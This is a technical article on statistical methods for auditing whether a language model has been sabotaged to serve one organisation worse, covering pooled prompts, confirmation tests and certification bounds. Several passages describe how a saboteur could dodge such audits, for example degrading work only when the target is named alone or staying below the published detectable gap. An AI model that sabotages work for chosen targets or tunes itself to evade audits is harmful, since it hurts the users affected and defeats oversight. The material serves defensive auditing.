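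The design does not reduce the number of answers needed to search among 100 organisations if each prompt names only one. The organisations are then 100 values of a single trait, and each value still needs its own answers. The auditor can still vary the user's country or job in the same prompts without collecting more answers.

As with fairness gerrymandering, a factorial design can miss a target defined by a combination of traits, because opposite effects cancel in the average. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment on attitudes to immigrants in which the averages suggested little difference between countries of origin. Those averages could hide differences among particular kinds of applicant or respondent. Adding every two-way interaction to the regression is an unsafe remedy because it reduces power and can make the p-values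 invalid.

Auditors can use even fewer answers by testing only some of the combinations, but then they cannot tell certain effects apart. With three yes-or-no traits, an auditor could test four of the eight combinations by including the third trait exactly when the first two are both present or both absent. *Causal Inference for Multiple Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (2019) shows that the third trait's effect is then indistinguishable from the interaction of the first two. This design is reasonable only if that interaction is negligible, which is a bad assumption when a saboteur may have chosen a combination of traits as the target.

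Models may also react to the list of traits itself. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) gave eleven open models and about 2,000 survey participants the same descriptions of people, which varied several traits at once. Social scientists use such descriptions partly to make human respondents less guarded. The instruction-tuned models reacted in the opposite way and tended to favour marginalised groups, although negative biases towards those groups persisted in less explicit tests. Some models, for instance, gave answers that indicated more social closeness to people from Syria than to people from Poland, while the human participants were biased against people from mainly Muslim countries. An audit that states six traits in every prompt may therefore measure how the model behaves when identity is conspicuous.

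### Naming several organisations in one prompt

Laboratories can find one infected blood sample among many by mixing samples and testing the mixture. An auditor could try the same with organisations' names, for example by asking for code that 50 organisations will share. If the model fails on 15% of such tasks, the target is probably among the 50, and the auditor can halve the group and test again. Halving seven times is enough to narrow 100 organisations to one.

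If a pooled prompt preserved the target's full gap, searching by halves would save many answers, because each answer would carry evidence about many organisations. About 810 answers per halving would lead to the target 90% of the time. A final test with about 350 fresh answers to prompts naming only the remaining organisation would bring the overall power to 80%, for a total of about 6,000 answers. If there is no target, the halvings end at an arbitrary organisation, and the final test wrongly flags it only 5% of the time.

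The gap may shrink when the target is only one name among many. If a prompt names $g$ organisations and keeps a fraction $f$ of the gap, the auditor needs $1/g$ as many pools but $1/f^2$ as many answers for each. Ignoring the follow-up tests, the cost changes by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{g f^2}$$

so pooling saves answers only if $f$ is greater than $1/\sqrt{g}$. With ten names, the pooled prompt has to keep at least 1.6 of the target's 5 points. If the gap instead shrinks in proportion to the number of names, to half a point, pooling takes ten times as many answers as separate tests.

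A similar penalty appears in *Group Testing* (2019), a survey of the mathematics. For a small number of targets, the number of pooled tests needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. But if each target goes unnoticed in a pool with probability $\vartheta$, the bound on the number of tests grows in proportion to $1/(1-\vartheta)^2$, so it is four times as large when a target registers only half the time. *Group Testing in the High Dilution Regime* (2021) adds that the right pool size depends on the strength of this dilution. An auditor can't measure the dilution without a known target, and a saboteur could make the model degrade its work only when the target's name appears alone, which pooled tests would miss.

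A pool can also look normal if it includes an organisation that the model favours and that lowers the failure rate by as much as the target raises it. *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015) describes a halving method, first proposed for computer simulations, that rules this out by assuming that all the effects go in the same direction. An auditor who can't assume that should repeat the search with different random pools, so that the same two organisations are not always together.

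A list of names may also affect the answers in ways unrelated to the target. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four candidates, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, about twice the largest demographic effect in the same rankings. An auditor who pools names should therefore rotate their order and measure the baseline with lists of the same length.

Asking the model to compare the organisations directly would be a mistake. In the same study, the models ranked candidates with identical applications as equal every time. When asked the purpose of such a prompt, they called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, but they volunteered that explanation only 2% of the time when the applications differed in quality. A pooled prompt should look like an ordinary request for one piece of work that several organisations will use, which is plausible for four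 names but much less so for 50.

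## Confirming a flagged group and reporting a clean result

An auditor can check a flag on an organisation by collecting new answers from the model. A search that flags no organisations is harder to interpret, because it may have missed one the model disfavors.

### Testing again on fresh answers

Suppose the auditor has 253 answers for each of 100 organisations and picks the one with the most failures. That organisation is the target about half the time. The auditor then collects 253 fresh answers for it alone. The second test has a single hypothesis, fixed before the new answers arrive, so the ordinary 5% threshold applies and the power is 80% again. The audit therefore confirms the target about $0.5 \times 0.8 = 40\%$ of the time, compared with 30% for a Bonferroni correction on the first answers alone. The second test requires only 1% more answers.

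Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) explain in *Inference conditional on selection* that the second test is valid however the auditor chose the organisation, even after browsing the results with no recorded plan. Reusing the first answers is much less reliable. In a simulation with no real differences between candidates, the ordinary 90% interval for the top-ranked candidate contained its true value less than 1% of the time.

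A Bonferroni correction only partly fixes this. In another simulation, where one candidate was truly the best, the corrected 90% intervals contained the true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when a different candidate ranked first. A corrected interval from the search data is therefore least reliable when the auditor has picked an organisation the model does not disfavour.

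Neufeld and colleagues also review a method that needs no new data. It asks how surprising the top result is, given that it beat the runner-up. If the top organisation's gap is $y$ standard errors and the runner-up's is $l$, the p-value is

$$\frac{1-\Phi(y)}{1-\Phi(l)}$$

With a top gap of 3.0 standard errors, the p-value is 0.02 if the runner-up is at 1.5 and 0.22 if it is at 2.5. Among 99 organisations the model does not disfavor, the largest gap is usually around 2.5 standard errors, so a disfavored one would need a gap of about 3.4 to pass the test, slightly more than Bonferroni requires. The method suits researchers who can't collect more data, but an auditor of a language model usually can.

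The fresh answers also correct the inflated estimate of the gap, if the auditor reports them regardless of the result. If auditors publish only the confirmations that pass, a true gap of 5 points will appear as 5.8 on average, because samples that happen to show a small gap go unreported. The estimate is still rough with 253 answers, since its 95% interval extends about 4.4 points either side. Narrowing that to 2 points either side takes about 1,225 answers.

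A 5% threshold may be too lenient for an accusation. If only one model in ten disfavours anybody, 54% of the organisations confirmed with 253 answers would be innocent. With 935 fresh answers, the auditor can use a 1% threshold and still have 99% power, and about 16% of the confirmed organisations would be innocent. If the search produced five suspects instead of one, the second test needs its own correction. Testing each suspect at the 1% level takes about 399 answers per suspect for 80% power, or roughly 2,000 in total.

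The auditor should collect the new answers on new tasks. If the organisation's name happened to cause the model to fail on a few of the original tasks, running them again would reproduce the failures. The auditor should also decide on the wording, the score and the number of answers beforehand. Repeating a failed confirmation until one succeeds brings back the multiple comparisons problem.

### Decoys and a holdout rule

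Repantis and colleagues combine a search and a confirmation in a procedure called JANUS, which looks for properties of questions that are associated with higher or lower error rates. The auditor first sets aside part of the data as a holdout. In the rest, JANUS compares the error rates of questions with and without each property. It then creates decoys by shuffling a property's yes-or-no labels among the questions, which breaks any link with the errors but keeps the group sizes the same.

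If $D$ of $K$ decoys and $R$ of $L$ real properties show a difference above some threshold, the estimated share of false findings is

$$\frac{(L/K)\,D}{\max(1, R)}$$

JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below 10%. It then confirms a property only if the holdout difference has the same direction, is at least 10 points, and is based on enough questions in both groups.

The researchers measured false findings by shuffling the errors 50,000 times, which made any finding false. With the 41 properties they tested on LongBench v2, a set of questions about long documents, JANUS selected at least one property in 23.0% of runs before the holdout check. Benjamini–Hochberg, with the same 10% target, did so in 4.6%. After the holdout check, the rates fell to 8.5% for JANUS and 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg.

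The high rate comes mostly from using too few decoys. With 41 properties and 100 decoys, a single property passes only if no decoy matches it, because one match would put the estimate at 41%. If all 141 differences were independent draws from the same distribution, the largest would still belong to a real property $41/141 = 29\%$ of the time. Ties and overlapping properties bring this down towards the observed 23%. With 1,000 decoys, the rate fell to 9.8%. Decoys require no new answers from the model, so there is little reason to use only 100. For yes-or-no properties, an exact permutation test avoids the problem altogether.

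The holdout rule is also weaker than a test on fresh answers. The LongBench holdout had 60 questions, so the standard error of the difference between two groups is about 13 points even when the groups are the same size. A chance pattern would therefore meet the 10-point minimum in the right direction more than a fifth of the time, compared with 5% for a proper test.

The same rule can reject real gaps. In simulations with one real effect, JANUS confirmed differences of 5 to 15 points in under 10% of runs for every audit size tried. For 80% power, the difference had to be about 36 points in the two smaller searches and 46 in the LongBench search. More data would not help confirm a 5-point gap, because the rule requires a measured difference of at least 10 points. In the running example, a target served at 15% would pass the rule only about 1% of the time with 253 fresh answers, and even less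 often with more.

On real data, JANUS found a large effect that the researchers had built in. Claude Haiku 4.5 made errors on 65% of questions that needed a long chain of lookups and on 7.5% of the others. JANUS and Benjamini–Hochberg confirmed the same six properties, five of which were versions of this effect. Neither method confirmed any property on two public benchmarks. With about 115 or 150 questions, a clean result does not rule out moderate differences, as Repantis and colleagues acknowledge.

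### Not flagged and certified

To say that a group is treated acceptably, an auditor needs evidence that its gap is small. Cherian and Candès provide this with simultaneous bounds. The auditor chooses a tolerance and calculates an upper bound $U(G)$ on the true gap $\epsilon(G)$ of every group $G$, such that in large samples

$$P\big(\epsilon(G) \le U(G) \text{ for every group } G\big) = 95\%$$

The auditor can certify any group whose upper bound is below the tolerance. Lower bounds work the same way for flags.

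To find the bounds, the method resamples the records with replacement many times and recalculates every group's gap. Each time, it records the largest difference between a group's recalculated gap and its original gap, scaled for group size. The 95th percentile of these differences sets how far each bound lies from its measured gap. Because the method resamples whole records, it accounts for overlapping groups, and it can be less strict than Bonferroni.

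Cherian and Candès regard a false certificate as worse than a false flag, so they limit the chance of even one false certificate but control only the false discovery rate for flags. They applied both methods to the COMPAS risk scores of defendants, with 58 groups defined by race, sex and age. At a false discovery rate of 10%, the audit flagged nearly every group under 25 as having a rate of wrong high-risk labels more than 5 percentage points above average. The confidence bounds also supported part of the developer's defence. At 90% confidence, African-American defendants labelled high-risk were at least 1.87 percentage points more likely to reoffend than white defendants with the same label, so the label was no less accurate for African-American defendants.

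The guarantee is only approximate in small samples. In one simulation with a 90% target, all the bounds held 84% of the time with 100 records and 88% with 1,600. The share of acceptable groups that the method could certify rose from 15% to 74%.

In the running example, suppose the auditor wants to certify organisations as having a gap below 5 points, and corrects both the flags and the certificates for 100 organisations. The measured failure rate then leads to one of three results:

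| Result | With 253 answers each | With 1,650 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | Below 7.6% | Below 12.1% |
| Neither | 7.6% to 16.2% | 12.1% to 12.4% |
| Flagged | Above 16.2% | Above 12.4% |

If the model serves an organisation normally, 253 answers give that organisation only about a 10% chance of a certificate. An audit that flags nobody would therefore leave about 90 of the 100 organisations unresolved. With 1,650 answers per organisation, the audit would probably certify all of them, but that takes 165,000 answers in total.

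An auditor looking for a single target needs far fewer answers to certify that an organisation's gap is below 5 points. A false certificate can only go to an organisation whose gap is 5 points or more, whereas a false flag can fall on any of the 99 organisations the model serves normally. If at most one organisation has a gap that large, the auditor can test each organisation at the 5% level, without correction, and the chance of a false certificate is still at most 5%. With about 283 answers per organisation, each organisation the model serves normally then has an 80% chance of being certified.

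The correction is also unnecessary if the auditor wants only to report that every organisation is within the tolerance. That report is wrong only if an organisation that exceeds the tolerance passes its own test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. However, all 100 organisations must pass before the auditor can make the report. If the model disfavors none of them, the auditor needs about 830 answers per organisation for an 80% chance that they all pass.

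Researchers in other parts of machine learning also mistake non-significant results for evidence of no difference. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audits published claims that compressing a model loses no quality, and finds that studies often detect no difference because their samples are too small. It recommends declaring a margin in advance and testing whether the difference lies within it. The required sample size should be calculated from how often paired answers actually change, which changes the result by a factor of 2.3 to 14.7 compared with treating the two sets of answers as independent.

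*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) instead reports the tightest margin the data support, so readers can apply their own tolerance. For an organisation measured at exactly 10% on 253 answers, the margin is 3.5 points if only that organisation was tested and 7.9 points if the bounds must hold for all 100 organisations.

An auditor can also check the whole procedure by planting a known effect. Vohra and Ravikiran did this in their study of hiring, loan and emergency-room decisions. Their method reliably recovered planted effects of 0.25 or more, but not effects as small as those in dispute, so they gave more weight to their bounds on the size of the bias than to this check.

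### A null result across eight sectors

A study of AI-generated code shows how much a clean result depends on sample size. In *SECDRIFT*, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026) tested whether models write less secure code when the prompt describes a critical industry, such as nuclear power or healthcare. They gave seven models nine coding tasks, with five runs each. Each task had a neutral version and two versions for each of eight sectors, one that changed only the terminology and one full industry version. This made 5,355 evaluations, but one model returned nothing. Two automatic analysers checked the code for vulnerabilities.

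The analysers flagged 14.0% of programs from neutral prompts and 11.4% from industry prompts, a difference that was not significant. The rates for individual sectors ranged from 9.4% to 13.5%, and none differed significantly from the baseline, even without correction for multiple comparisons.

The researchers added two placebo sectors, e-commerce and online education, which are not critical infrastructure. This was a useful control because the industry prompts had also changed the tasks. All of them dropped the example and the list of parameters, and six of the nine changed what the program had to accept. The placebo prompts made the same changes, and the analysers flagged 10.5% of the resulting programs. If anything lowered the rate slightly, it was probably not the critical sectors themselves.

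Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran call this a substantive null and not just a result of low power. They give the smallest detectable gap for a sector as about 9 points, but that is correct only for a fall. For two estimated rates $p_0$ and $p_1$, based on $n_0$ and $n_1$ programs, it comes from

$$\left|2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_0}\right| = (z_\alpha + z_\beta)\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}}$$

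The baseline had 235 programs and each sector had about 245. With a two-sided test and a Bonferroni correction for eight sectors, $z_\alpha$ is 2.73 and the right-hand side is 0.33. Starting from 14.0%, the smallest detectable changes are therefore a fall to 4.8% or a rise of 13 points to 27.1%.

CrowdStrike reported a shift of 8.2 points for DeepSeek-R1. A sector would need a measured rise of about 10 points to be significant after correction, so the test would miss a true rise of 8.2 points about two times in three, mainly because the baseline sample is small. With a very large baseline sample and the same number of programs per sector, power would rise from about 35% to 73%.

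The bounds are more informative than the power calculation here because the measured rates happened to be low. After correcting for eight sectors, the upper bound on the rise is about 7.3 points for nuclear power, which had the highest rate, and lower for the other sectors. If the programs count as independent, the data therefore narrowly rule out an 8.2-point rise in any sector, but not a 5-point rise.

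However, those bounds apply to the average of six models. DeepSeek-R1 returned code for only 43% of prompts, which left 10 programs for its baseline and about 20 per sector. If that model alone had become 8.2 points worse in one sector, the sector's combined rate would have risen by about 0.7 points, too little for anyone to notice.

The tasks further limited what the test could detect. On six of the nine, the analysers flagged no programs. On a seventh, they flagged every program in the baseline, so the rate could not rise. For the overall rate to rise by 8.2 points, the rate on the remaining two tasks would have had to jump from 16% to over 50%, unless programs for the first six began to trigger warnings. The researchers also reviewed 90 programs from those six tasks by hand and judged 24 vulnerable, including 14 of the 15 that handled web pages. A model could therefore have written worse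 code for one sector on the six tasks without changing the measured rate.

SecDrift tested industries, not politically sensitive places or groups, so it does not contradict CrowdStrike's finding. It provides decent evidence against a large sector effect shared by several models, but very little evidence about an effect in only one of them.

### Uncorrected subgroup statistics in court

In the age discrimination case *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works*, the Third Circuit did not let a missing correction automatically disqualify the plaintiffs' statistics, because the federal rules of evidence require only that an expert have good grounds. According to the trial court's 2015 opinion, the plaintiffs' expert had three significant results between 2.15 and 2.46 standard errors, so the smallest two-sided p-value was about 0.014. That misses the Bonferroni threshold for four age groups, 0.0125, and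 for five, 0.01, so the dispute over which number he had tested made little difference. But the groups overlapped heavily, and a method that accounted for this overlap, such as shuffling the dismissals among employees, would have set a looser threshold, which the strongest result might have passed.

The appeals court's tolerance may not extend to an audit of 100 organisations. Its opinion cites a case in which another judge applied Holm's correction because an expert had made a substantial number of comparisons. That judge relied on an article that described the danger as arising at 20 to 40 comparisons or more. The appeals court also warned that choosing age limits to produce a result may invalidate the usual tests. It suggested checking whether a finding holds under other limits and whether the chosen limits can be justified without relying on the data.

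Employees aged 60 and over, for example, were neither flagged nor cleared. The plaintiffs' expert left them out because the company had dismissed only 14 of them, too few for a useful test. The company's expert counted them as a fifth group, which made the threshold for the other four stricter.

### What an audit report should state

Readers can judge a flag or a clean result only if the report gives them enough information to redo the calculation:

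- The report should list every candidate group tested, including those dropped early, and explain where the list came from.
- It should count all the comparisons, including every score, wording, kind of task and model that the auditor analysed separately, and say which of them were planned.
- It should name the correction and the error rate it controls, and mention any candidates that got a looser threshold.
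- It should give the number of answers and failures for each candidate and for the baseline, and say how many different tasks they cover.
- It should state the smallest detectable gap for a single candidate after correction.
- For a flagged group, it should give the estimate from fresh answers separately from the one that led to the flag. For the others, it should give upper bounds on their gaps.

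Arcuschin and colleagues provide much of this for their automated search. The median bias they report is 3.1 points, below the 4.6 points that the search can reliably detect in a typical setting, so the search could easily have missed other biases of about 3 points.

In the running example, an auditor with a clean result would report testing 100 named organisations with 253 answers each, using one score and a Bonferroni correction, and flagging none. The auditor would also report that the smallest detectable gap was a little over 8 points. A reader might initially think the model equally likely to disfavour one organisation by 5 points or to treat them all alike. After this result, that reader should still put the chance that the model disfavours one at about 41%. With 664 answers per organisation, a clean result would lower that chance to about 17%.

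A saboteur can also use the published smallest detectable gap to estimate how much worse the model can serve its target without much risk of detection. Keeping the figure secret would hardly help, since anyone who knows the number of answers and the correction can calculate it. An auditor who worries about this can publish the figure after the audit and keep the size of the next audit secret.
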